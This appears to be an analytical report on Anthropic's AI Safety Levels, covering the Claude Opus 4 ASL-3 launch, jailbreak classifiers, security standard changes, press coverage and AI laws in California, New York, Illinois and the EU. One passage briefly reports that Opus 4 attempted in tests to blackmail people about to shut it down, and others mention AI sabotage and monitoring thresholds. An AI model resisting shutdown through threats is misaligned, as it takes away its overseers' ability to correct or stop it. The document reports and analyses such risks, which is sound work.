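On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 Standard. It kept the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2, according to the system card for the two models. Opus 4 had clearly outperformed its predecessor on some of the stand-in tests, and some outside experts who tried to get dangerous help from it found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before.

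Techzim's *Claude Opus 4 Pushes Boundaries* (2025) highlighted one figure from the system card. In a trial on acquiring biological weapons, participants who used the model wrote plans that scored 2.53 times as high as those of participants with only the internet. Anthropic considered this close enough to the threshold that it could not rule out a need for ASL-3. The figure measures the quality of written plans, and nobody knows how much a better plan raises the chance that an attack succeeds.

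Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 needed the stronger safeguards. It said it might return to ASL-2 if further tests showed they were unnecessary, and it had already concluded that the model did not require ASL-4. "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky," Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME. Level 3 therefore described the safeguards accurately, but it indicated only that Anthropic could not rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them.

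### The safeguards and who judged them

Most of the new deployment measures concern universal jailbreaks, ways of prompting a model that reliably get past its protections. Biosecurity experts had told Anthropic that a model could add to the danger mainly by helping someone over a long period and many exchanges, so Anthropic did not try to block every publicly available fact. Separate AI systems called classifiers monitor requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of harmful material, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic also reviews past traffic for attacks that got through, pays researchers who report jailbreaks, and retrains the classifiers on what it finds. It can exempt organisations it has vetted.

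The classifiers sometimes stop harmless conversations. Kaj Sotala, a LessWrong user, reported that Claude Opus broke off in the middle of a sentence about how a fictional galactic empire might control its frontier planets. He guessed that a reference to the setting's genetically engineered characters had triggered a filter.

Anthropic described more than 100 security controls in its summary of the measures. Some are common in careful organisations, such as requiring two people to authorise access to the weights. A less common one limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. If a model's weights filled one terabyte and an intruder could send out no more than 10 megabytes a second, for example, the theft would take about 28 hours, which would give the company time to notice. Like the inward airflow of a BSL-3 room, the control limits what escapes when something goes wrong. Anthropic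 designed these measures against criminals, terrorists and other non-state attackers, and it told TIME that it still considered itself vulnerable to attack by states.

Under Anthropic's rules, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the safeguards meet the standard, then share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Kaplan had become Responsible Scaling Officer the previous October, so TIME's main source on the decision was one of the two people responsible for it.

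Anthropic also narrowed the security standard shortly before it had to meet it. In October 2024 it had committed to guard against most insiders, except highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The version that took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the launch, excludes any insider who has, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, called this exclusion dubious because many attackers could hack an insider. He presumed that Anthropic had been unable to meet the old standard. That motive is a guess, but the two versions of the policy do differ as he describes. The standard was still called ASL-3, so readers who followed only the number could not have noticed the change.

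The redefinition also made an earlier promise hard to check. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model. By May 2025 it had described abilities that would call for ASL-4, such as substantially helping a moderately funded state weapons programme, but had left the safeguards to a future update. Whether this broke the promise depends on whether Opus 4 was "an ASL-3 model", a term Anthropic had dropped from its definitions. Its own report on the activation still mentions the need to protect "ASL-3 models".

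Readers had trouble with this too. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused the company of weakening its promises. Under the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the article, one reader asked how Anthropic distinguished a model that had reached ASL-3 from one it treated as if it had, and whether the difference meant the company had not "technically" broken its commitment.

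### How reporters described level 3

Three articles can be compared on whether they mention the biosafety origin, who they say wrote the levels, who they say checks compliance, and what they take "level 3" to grade. Perrigo reported the launch for TIME on 22 May in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. Crouse (2025) covered it for TechRepublic five days later in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*. The third, a Bloomberg Businessweek profile, was written before the launch, when Anthropic expected to reach ASL-3 soon. The sample is small and hand-picked, so it can show that a reading occurred but not how common it was.

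| Article | Biosafety origin | Who wrote the levels | Who checks compliance | What level 3 grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perrigo, TIME | Not mentioned | Anthropic | Anthropic, with no outside penalty for a breach | Protection |
| Crouse, TechRepublic | Not mentioned | Anthropic | Not mentioned | Protection, but also "level 3 risks" |
| Bloomberg Businessweek | "loosely modeled" on US "biosafety lab standards" | Anthropic | No formal check mentioned; staff might object to a breach | Danger |

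All three attribute the levels to the company, so none would have led a reader to think a public body had written them. Newspapers covering the 2023 Senate hearing likewise presented safety as Anthropic's own claim about itself.

Perrigo was by far the clearest on oversight. He wrote that the company itself, "not regulators or lawmakers", judges whether it is fully complying, and that it could change or abandon the policy at will. The Bloomberg Businessweek reporter came closest to naming a check on the company, noting that Anthropic had hired former OpenAI researchers, some of whom had criticised OpenAI for moving away from its safety commitments. The reporter presumed they would speak up if Anthropic did the same. Objections from staff can be a real restraint but do not amount to inspection.

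Readers of the magazine that mentioned biosafety were the most likely to assume that somebody inspects the levels, because only the other magazine told its readers who judges compliance. But the comparison takes up only half a sentence and is qualified with "loosely", and nothing in the article implies that anyone inspects the levels. Nobody asked its readers what they had concluded.

Other outlets differed on what they took level 3 to grade. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) reported that Anthropic was classifying the model "as a Level 3 on the company's four-point scale", meaning that it posed significantly higher risk. The American Bazaar called it a "level three risk" on a four-point scale, but its wording is so close to Axios's that the two reports may not be independent. Xataka On's *Claude 4 Envisions a Future Where AI Models Could Blackmail*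 listed the ASLs as kinds of AI system, in terms close to the 2023 definitions.

By contrast, The Decoder's *Anthropic introduces Claude 4 models and activates strict safety standards* described ASL-3 as measures against misuse and theft, and added that it was unclear whether Opus 4 strictly required them. Techzim also wrote of ASL-3 "protocols". Obsolete mixed the two meanings, explaining that test results determine a model's risk level while also reporting that Opus 4 was the first to trigger ASL-3. *AISN 56 Google Releases Veo 3*, an issue of an AI safety newsletter, called Opus 4 the first model "to meet" Anthropic's ASL-3 safety measures, which could suggest that the model had passed a test.

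Reporters who treated level 3 as a grade of danger left out the most important qualification. Axios reported that Anthropic had classified its model as more dangerous, but Anthropic had said that it could not tell whether the model was, and had chosen the stronger safeguards for that reason. The "four-point scale" was also wrong, because Anthropic had never set a highest ASL. The biosafety scale does have four levels, but reporters more likely took the number from the last level Anthropic had described.

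The higher levels were easy to get wrong because by 2025 Anthropic numbered its thresholds as well as its safeguards, and the two numbers did not always match. A model that passes the threshold called CBRN-3 needs ASL-3 safeguards, and Anthropic expected one that passes CBRN-4 to need ASL-4. But AI R&D-4, the threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, requires only ASL-3 security and a written case that the company has dealt with the risk of the model pursuing aims of its own. Bloomberg Businessweek told readers that a model with this ability would be at ASL-4.

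Reading level 3 as a sign of danger does not fit neatly with the charge that the biosafety name reassures people. Axios reported the level alongside the model's attempts, in tests, to blackmail people who were about to shut it down, and a reader would probably have found "Level 3" alarming. The number still helped Anthropic in one way, because reporters could present the first use of level 3 as a company doing what it had said it would do. Perrigo called it the policy's "first real test" and wrote that Anthropic had so far kept to it. Perrigo based that credit on a promise and a visible step up the scale, and could give it without mentioning laboratories.

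### RAND's security levels

Anthropic's abbreviation, ASL, also differs by one letter from SL, which the research organisation RAND uses for its security levels. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) sets out five of these, SL1 to SL5, according to the strength of the attacker each should withstand. Anthropic lists RAND's work among the guidance for its own security standard.

Anthropic's ASL numbers don't match RAND's SL numbers. Stein-Perlman warned that "ASL is different from SL; ASL-4 is like SL5". Anthropic says that ASL-4 security should stop states from stealing the weights, and Stein-Perlman thinks this takes RAND's highest level. The two scales are closer at level 3. He considered SL3 right for the models of 2025 and thought Anthropic's stated protections would be adequate if the company's claims were true, though he doubted the exclusion of insiders.

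The difference matters because other companies use RAND's scale. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that it had put SL2 security in place, and its plans went up to SL4, for AI that can fully automate AI research at a competitive cost. An official comparing the companies by number would think Google DeepMind planned to match Anthropic's ASL-4, when on Stein-Perlman's reading it planned something weaker. Biosafety levels don't have this problem because laboratories take the numbers from a shared manual.

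### Whether a borrowed name changes beliefs

The articles show what readers could have learned, but not whether the biosafety comparison would have changed anyone's mind. The best-known experiments on a related question are in *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), in which the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave students a short report on rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. Half read that crime was a beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting it. The crime figures were the same in both versions.

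The students then suggested what the city should do. Over 70% of those who had read about a beast proposed enforcement, such as more police and tougher sentences, against about 55% of those who had read about a virus. The others leaned towards social reform, such as better schools and help for the poor. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked which part of the report had influenced them, most students pointed to the statistics and very few mentioned the metaphor. In another experiment, the metaphor came at the end of the report and had no effect. The psychologists concluded that the metaphor works by shaping how people take in the information that follows.

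Gerard Steen, Gudrun Reijnierse and Christian Burgers dispute the result in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014). They ran four experiments with similar texts and added a version without any metaphor, which the original study lacked. In two of the experiments they also asked people for their preferences before the reading. They found no effect of the metaphor. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever version they read.

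Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015) that public opinion on crime had shifted since their first study, so researchers needed to measure again how people viewed the possible answers. When they did so, they again found that the metaphor had an influence. Both sides could be right if the effect is real but small, and appears only when the possible answers divide clearly between the two metaphors. This evidence is too weak to support the claim that one borrowed word changes policy preferences by 15 points or more.

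Even a firm result would apply only partly to the biosafety comparison. The beast and virus metaphors described the problem, while the biosafety name describes a remedy. Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked which policy people preferred, whereas critics of the ASLs worry about how far people trust a policy and whether they think somebody inspects it. The students also faced no consequences from their choices, and a minister with officials to consult may be harder to sway. If a metaphor's position matters as much as the original study suggests, though, Anthropic placed its comparison well, because it comes where the levels first appear in both the 2023 policy and the 2024 announcement.

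Matthijs Maas (2023), a researcher on law and AI, examined comparisons closer to this case in *AI is Like…*, a review of 55 metaphors for AI and why they matter for policy. He argued that a metaphor can influence which problems policymakers notice and which existing laws they think apply, and he warned against using one without examining where it fails. Someone who thinks of a model as a pathogen will ask about containment, while someone who thinks of it as a product will ask about liability. His argument is a good reason to expect the biosafety comparison to matter, but a review of metaphors can't show how much any one of them changed a decision.

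More recent evidence on AI is mostly about what people already think. For *From Tools to Thieves* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues spent a year asking Americans for a metaphor that expressed how they saw AI, and collected over 12,000 responses. The metaphors helped predict how much people trusted AI and how willing they were to use it. That does not show that the metaphors produced the trust, since people who already trust AI may choose friendlier ones.

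No published experiment appears to have tested the effect of the biosafety name itself on officials or anyone else. Researchers could easily run one with the Bloomberg Businessweek profile by deleting the half sentence that contains the name and comparing readers of the two versions.

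## What AI laws and codes of practice adopted, 2024 to 2026

Statutes are better evidence of what officials took from Anthropic's scheme than newspaper articles are, because statute drafters had to choose words that would bind companies. They could adopt the biosafety name, the ranked levels, or only the duty to publish a safety framework and follow it.

Between August 2024 and July 2026, legislators in California, New York and Illinois passed bills on frontier AI, and experts appointed by the European Commission wrote a code of practice. None of these texts models its safety frameworks on biosafety or calls for AI Safety Levels. The European code requires graded thresholds, while the state laws allow them. An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed, had no graded thresholds but would have placed stricter requirements on developers than the later state laws.

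### California's vetoed bill

The California Legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) eleven months after Anthropic published its levels. The bill would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million, and to some expensive modifications of such models. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a "safety and security protocol" and make senior staff responsible for following it. The protocol would have had to explain how the company would test the model and when it would shut the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check compliance.

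SB 1047 set a single pass-or-fail test for every model it covered. It barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or enabling "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The bill did not set stricter safeguards for models that came close to failing.

The bill's figure of 10²⁶ operations probably comes from President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 rather than from the Future of Life Institute's table, where the same figure marks ASL-3. The bill and the order both use the phrase "integer or floating-point operations".

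The bill was strict even though it had no graded levels. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked each developer every year. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for a later violation.

One clause would have let a judge deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care consider whether its protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of developers with comparably powerful models. A lawyer could then have compared another developer's weak protocol with Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic's levels might therefore have helped to set a legal standard without appearing in the statute.

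Senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored the bill, called it a "commonsense measure" to codify commitments that large AI companies had already made (ASIS International, *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*). This was only partly true, because the bill also included fines, which no company had committed to paying. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 (Tech Policy Press, *California Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024).

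### The clause on tiers in SB 53

Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which relied more on disclosure than SB 1047 had. In June, a working group on frontier models published its final report, which strongly emphasized transparency and reporting. Wiener amended SB 53 in July to incorporate the group's findings, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

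*California SB 53* (2025) keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and places its main duties on developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. These developers must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, "which may include multiple-tiered thresholds", and how it applies safeguards based on those assessments.

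Together these two requirements put the form of an if-then commitment into law. The developer must say how it will recognise a dangerous ability and how the result will affect its safeguards, but it chooses the abilities, the number of thresholds and the safeguards. The clause on tiers begins with "may", so a single threshold like Amazon's and a five-grade scheme like NVIDIA's are both acceptable. The drafters probably wanted wording that would fit companies' existing frameworks, which by then differed a good deal.

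California's legislature set its own definition of catastrophic risk, which must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. This threshold is far lower than the one in Anthropic's 2023 policy, so a cyberattack that caused $5 billion in damage would not meet Anthropic's original definition but could meet California's. Anthropic now addresses these legal requirements partly through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework.

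### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California acted. That version required a "safety and security protocol", the term used in SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

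The negotiated version closely follows California's SB 53, which Hochul and legislative leaders used as their framework, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the amendment replaced the protocol with California's term, "frontier AI framework". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also repeats SB 53's words "which may include multiple-tiered thresholds".

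New York tightened some of the duties around that clause. It requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic, whereas California requires only a description of the developer's approach. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours in New York, compared with 15 days in California. They must also register with a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services and help pay the office's costs.

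The law firm Davis Polk (2026) describes the RAISE Act as creating "two-tiered requirements", but the tiers apply to developers. Every company that trains a large enough model has some duties, and companies with more than $500 million in revenue have more. How dangerous a model is does not affect its developer's tier.

The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* requires large developers to publish a frontier AI framework from 1 January 2028 and allows "multiple-tiered thresholds", the same phrase used in California's law. The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as modelled largely on the laws of California and New York, and as the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models.

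The clause therefore became law in three states because two of them followed California's text, which is much weaker evidence of its appeal than three separate decisions would be. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that Newsom's signing statement described the law as a blueprint for other states. OpenAI has endorsed the resulting laws as the basis for a de facto national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

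Another Illinois bill, SB 3444, ties tiers to action more explicitly. A developer would explain how it decides whether a model has reached a threshold, and could again use several tiers. For each tier, it would give only "an illustrative summary" of the actions it might take.

### The European tiers

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, which it describes as posing "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* gives these companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter, dated July 2025, requires graded thresholds and gives the most detailed instructions for them.

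A company that signs the chapter must write a safety and security framework and identify the systemic risks its model could create. For each risk, it must define "systemic risk tiers" based on what models can do. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. A company may use other criteria where tiers do not suit a risk, except for the dangers the code singles out, such as help with biological weapons.

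The framework must also describe in general terms the safeguards the company would need once a model reached each tier. It must estimate when the company expects to have a model beyond the highest tier its models have already reached, and explain the estimate. When the company compares a model with its tiers, it must leave a safety margin for weak tests, later improvements in the model, and safeguards that people might get around. If the risk is unacceptable, the company may not proceed until it has reduced and reassessed it.

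These rules partly address Kasirzadeh's complaint that undefined upper levels let developers put off the hardest safeguards. A company has to know what the next tier is before a model gets there. But the code calls for only a "high-level description" of the safeguards, so Anthropic's unfinished outline of ASL-4 in May 2025 might have been enough.

Under the code, companies choose the names of their own tiers. The rules for estimating risk come closest to a grading vocabulary, giving "moderate" and "critical" as examples of scores. These are ordinary corporate terms, closer to OpenAI's grades than to Anthropic's. The code cites RAND's report on protecting model weights, the source of the SL scale, as an example of relevant security guidance. It mentions biology as a danger to guard against, and in a reminder that safeguards against misuse should not unduly hinder useful biomedical work.

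The table separates the three things that a lawmaker could have borrowed. The texts appear in order of date.

| Text | Status | Biosafety name or AI Safety Levels | Graded thresholds | The developer's own framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | No | None | The developer publishes and follows a protocol; an auditor checks yearly |
| EU code, safety and security chapter | July 2025; voluntary | No | Required, as "systemic risk tiers" | The developer adopts and follows a framework; the EU's AI Office receives a full copy |
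| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | No | Allowed | The developer publishes and follows a framework |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, amended March 2026; in force from January 2027 | No | Allowed | The developer publishes and follows a framework |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026; framework duty from January 2028 | No | Allowed | The developer publishes and follows a framework; an auditor checks yearly |

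### What legal force adds to a company's levels

The American laws resemble the legal side of biosafety more than their wording suggests. SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own framework, much as the select agent regulations require a laboratory to follow its biosafety plan. But a laboratory must consider the BMBL when writing its plan, and frontier AI has no manual as settled. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", but the industry has no consensus on thresholds.

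The law can treat the same conduct differently at two companies because it holds each to its own framework. Suppose Meta and OpenAI each rate a new model High for cybersecurity, a grade at which Meta's framework of early 2026 forbids release and OpenAI's does not. If both companies release their models with the same safeguards, Meta has broken its framework, and so the law, while OpenAI has broken neither. This gives every developer a reason to promise less.

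Under SB 53, a developer can also lower its own standard, but it must publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4. If SB 53 had been in force and the change had counted as material, Anthropic could still have made it and published the justification as late as three weeks after the launch.

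The European code is stricter about timing. A company must confirm its framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market, so a change eight days before the launch would have come too late if the deadline also covers updates. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the tiers impose a similar constraint. Companies choose how much risk to accept, but they must do so in advance, so they cannot easily adjust their tolerance when they want to release a particular model.

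The laws have no counterpart to Anthropic's fixed baseline, the online resources of 2023. SB 53 excludes risk from information already publicly accessible in similar form from a source other than a foundation model. If instructions for a weapon appeared on a website next year, a model's ability to repeat them would no longer count. In the EU, a company need not follow the code's security rules for a model less capable than one anybody can download. Both rules reflect a reasonable view that protecting information is pointless once it is public, but a developer's duties can shrink as a result even if its own model has not changed.

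Outside inspection has increased, though unevenly. California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of serious incidents and confidential summaries of some risk assessments. SB 53 requires developers to describe in their frameworks their approach to using outside evaluators, but it does not require them to commission an audit. The EU's AI Office receives the unredacted framework and, before each model's release, a report on that model. Illinois goes further than any other state by requiring a yearly audit. In 2023 it was wrong to assume that somebody outside Anthropic checked its ASL-3 decisions, but that assumption will become partly correct as these laws take effect.

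Penalties are modest compared with those in SB 1047. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million when a large developer first fails to follow its own framework, and up to $3 million for later violations. Since a large developer has more than $500 million in revenue, the first penalty is always less than 0.2% of its annual revenue. Losing the trust of customers and officials would probably cost it more.

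SB 53 and the RAISE Act also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. This ban is relevant to the critics' complaint about the biosafety comparison, but it would be hard to use against the comparison. A prosecutor would have to show that a true statement misled people about who inspects Anthropic, and that the company had been unreasonable in making it.

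*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that "mere transparency is insufficient", citing AI companies' own 2025 warnings about biological threats. SB 53 requires somewhat more than disclosure, because developers must carry out their own safeguards. But a developer could comply by writing a weak framework and following it, so the objection is sound for the least careful companies, where it matters most.

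### How officials explained the frameworks

Officials who promoted these laws had other ways to make a safety framework sound familiar. The sponsor of the RAISE Act in the New York State Senate said the act would require the largest companies to "have a safety plan", and called this a safeguard people would expect from any company working on a potentially dangerous product. Hochul spoke of "a strong and sensible standard", and Wiener had appealed to common sense. A comparison with dangerous products may serve an elected official better than one with laboratories, because voters buy products and expect someone to be held responsible for the bad ones.

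SB 53 opens with sixteen legislative findings that explain why the legislature acted. They list hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as dangers, but mention neither AI Safety Levels nor biosafety levels. The legislature calls the documents that companies had been publishing "frontier AI frameworks", a term that covers both Anthropic's policy and its rivals'.

Findings and press statements are public documents that many people edit, and a legislator may well have heard or used the biosafety comparison in a meeting. If so, it did not seem useful enough to keep when the legislature gave its reasons in the statute.

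Anthropic's terms do appear beside the laws in at least one reference work, AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies from Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory. It includes Anthropic's October 2024 policy with its ASL Standards. According to the entry, the document "has been enacted by a private-sector company", and the entry for SB 53 uses the same verb for the State of California. The database clearly distinguishes the company's policy from the state's law, but the word "enacted" still gives the policy some of the standing of legislation, independently of its biosafety vocabulary.

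### Did Anthropic's policy inform the laws?

In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that the principles behind voluntary safety standards, including its own, "have helped to inform the development of early AI policy". It cited SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code as examples of governments starting to require frameworks for catastrophic risk. The claim is fairly modest, since Anthropic shares the credit with other companies and does not say that any government adopted its levels.

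The claim is best supported in California. In one of SB 53's findings, the legislature credits the major developers with having voluntarily established the publication of frameworks "as an industry best practice". It also explains that a law was needed because not all developers were reporting in a way that was "consistent and sufficient". The legislature treated the voluntary frameworks both as a model for the law and as proof that voluntary action was not enough.

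The change in vocabulary also suggests that SB 53's drafters borrowed from company policies. SB 1047 required a "safety and security protocol", and MultiState used the same term when it described the amended SB 53 in July 2025. By September the term was "frontier AI framework", a title some companies already used for their own policies. SB 1047 also lacked SB 53's tiers clause. In the year between the two bills, many more companies published frameworks, most of them with graded levels, so SB 53's drafters had many more examples to copy.

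But developers were one influence among several. The findings also credit the state's working group with recommending sound principles, and SB 1047 had already required a written protocol with tests and safeguards. Wiener said SB 1047 codified companies' commitments, but by August 2024 those included the Seoul pledge and OpenAI's framework as well as Anthropic's policy.

New York's RAISE Act adds little evidence beyond California's SB 53. It is based on SB 53 and repeats that law's finding about industry best practice almost word for word, so whatever Anthropic contributed reached New York through the California law.

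Anthropic could also have influenced the laws by lobbying for them. The same announcement mentions "the transparency approach we've been championing for frontier AI legislation", so Anthropic was arguing for such laws as well as setting an example. Its influence is easier to trace in Illinois, where late amendments to SB 315 addressed concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, a state agency and others, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. The amendments clarified who could carry out the audits, what the audits should cover and how to protect proprietary information. Asking legislators for such changes is ordinary political influence, which a company can exercise without ever having published a safety policy.

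The case that company frameworks influenced the European code rests on resemblance. Both use tiers based on capability, safeguards attached to each tier, and a safety margin. The code also requires a tier not yet reached, much as Anthropic promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model. But the code does not credit companies in the way that SB 53 does, and European regulators were already grading risk. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act banned some uses of AI, put strict duties on those it considered high-risk, and left most of the rest alone.

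The AI Act's earlier risk categories can explain why the Commission's experts were comfortable with grades, but they explain less about the grades the experts chose. The Act's categories depend mainly on what people use a system for, such as screening job applicants, while the code's tiers depend on what a model can do, whoever uses it. In this respect the tiers are much closer to the frameworks that companies began publishing in 2023.

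The drafters knew those frameworks. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs and vice-chairs describe themselves as independent experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking. According to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk about the chapter, two had worked at the UK's AI Safety Institute from its early days, and Markus Anderljung came from GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. Some of Anthropic's and ARC Evals' ideas may therefore have reached the EU through the UK, although ideas had also travelled the other way.

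Yoshua Bengio, one of the chairs, had co-authored *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper that used Anthropic's scale. The code he helped write a year later calls for "systemic risk tiers" but lets each company name them.

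## Why Anthropic stopped defining future levels in 2026

Anthropic had already withdrawn part of its promise to define ASL-4 in advance when the European code asked companies to describe a tier their models had not yet reached. In February 2026, it stopped defining future levels altogether.

### The first step back

On 31 March 2025, in version 2.1 of its policy, Anthropic dropped its commitment to write the tests for the next AI Safety Level by the time it developed models at the current one. Anthropic explained that keeping the commitment would add needless complexity because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It would instead reconsider its whole list of thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards. This explanation remains in the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026).

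This is a reasonable description of AI models. In 2023 a model could reach ASL-3 through weapons or through autonomy, as though the two dangers would arrive at about the same time and need the same protection. But a model's knowledge of virology and its skill at AI research can improve at different rates, and filters that block questions about viruses don't stop a model from automating a company's research. To write a single set of ASL-4 tests, Anthropic had to guess in advance which dangers belonged together.

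Biosafety levels, however, never depended on hazards coming in groups. Microbes also differ in several ways at once, but the biosafety manual groups precautions rather than microbes. Anthropic's argument therefore counts much more against levels of danger than against describing the next set of safeguards. Anthropic had already abandoned levels of danger in October 2024, when it redefined ASLs as sets of safeguards.

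When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, a journalist accused the company of backpedalling on its 2023 promise. The promise had covered both the abilities that would call for ASL-4 and the tests that would give warning of them, but Anthropic had published only the abilities. A company spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated. The journalist also objected that the change was hard to find. Anthropic did not mention the dropped promise in its main list of policy versions, and readers had to open a marked-up PDF to see it discussed.

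The spokesperson replied that Anthropic could not rewrite the policy whenever it liked, because the board had to approve changes. Board approval was a real requirement, but it did not stop Anthropic from withdrawing this promise 52 days before releasing its first model under ASL-3, when the company was probably already training that model.

### A strong argument in place of a level

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, is a complete rewrite. Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks every leading developer should do, and matches both to a list of dangerous abilities.

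| Threshold | What Anthropic plans to do regardless of others | What it recommends for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Helping expert-backed teams make novel weapons | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security near RAND's SL4 |
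| Sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily | Report on the systems' abilities, the monitoring and the overall risk | A strong argument that the systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automating or dramatically speeding up the work of large research teams | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI development and publish externally reviewed reports | Strong arguments covering outside attackers, the company's own staff and the models' aims |

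Higher ASLs would once have gone in the right-hand column. Anthropic wrote that it had built these recommendations around arguments "making a strong case for safety, rather than AI Safety Levels". Suppose a model could help a chemistry graduate make a known nerve agent. One developer might argue that its filters are too hard to get past, and another that it sells access only to customers it has vetted. Both could satisfy the recommendation, whereas a fixed list of controls might rule one out.

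Anthropic acknowledged that parties may differ greatly on what makes a risk assessment good. It would like outside bodies, and eventually governments, to judge whether a developer's arguments are strong. Until they do, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer judge the company's own arguments. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if Anthropic relies heavily on the claim that its models add little to the risk other developers already create.

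Under this approach, no regulator has set the target or will check the argument, which is the weakness Khlaaf and Myers West found in AI developers' safety cases. In biosafety terms, Anthropic kept the case-by-case risk assessment but dropped the standard sets of precautions that a laboratory chooses from after assessing the risk.

In a short appendix on ASLs, Anthropic explained that it still uses the term for the protections on existing models, but no longer lists controls for future abilities because it had found such lists "overly rigid". ASL-3 therefore remains in force, and ASL-4 has disappeared. In this one respect, ASLs now resemble biosafety levels more closely than they did in 2023, because they describe only precautions that already exist.

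Anthropic no longer acknowledges the resemblance to biosafety levels. Version 3.0 mentions biology only as a source of weapons and never uses the word "biosafety." The same was true of the October 2024 policy, though not of its announcement. The February 2026 announcement described the levels only as sets of safeguards that get stricter as models become more capable.

### The three reasons

The first of Anthropic's three reasons for the change was that the evidence was ambiguous. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would be a clear event it could show to governments and rivals. But its models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the models were safe, and the tests were too weak to show that they were dangerous. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous,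 and stronger models are available by the time such studies end.

Anthropic also blamed politics, saying that governments had moved slowly and had come to put competitiveness and growth first, and that discussion of safety had made little headway at the US federal level.

The last reason was that no company could meet the higher requirements alone. Anthropic cited RAND's finding that SL5, the security standard meant to stop the most capable states, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

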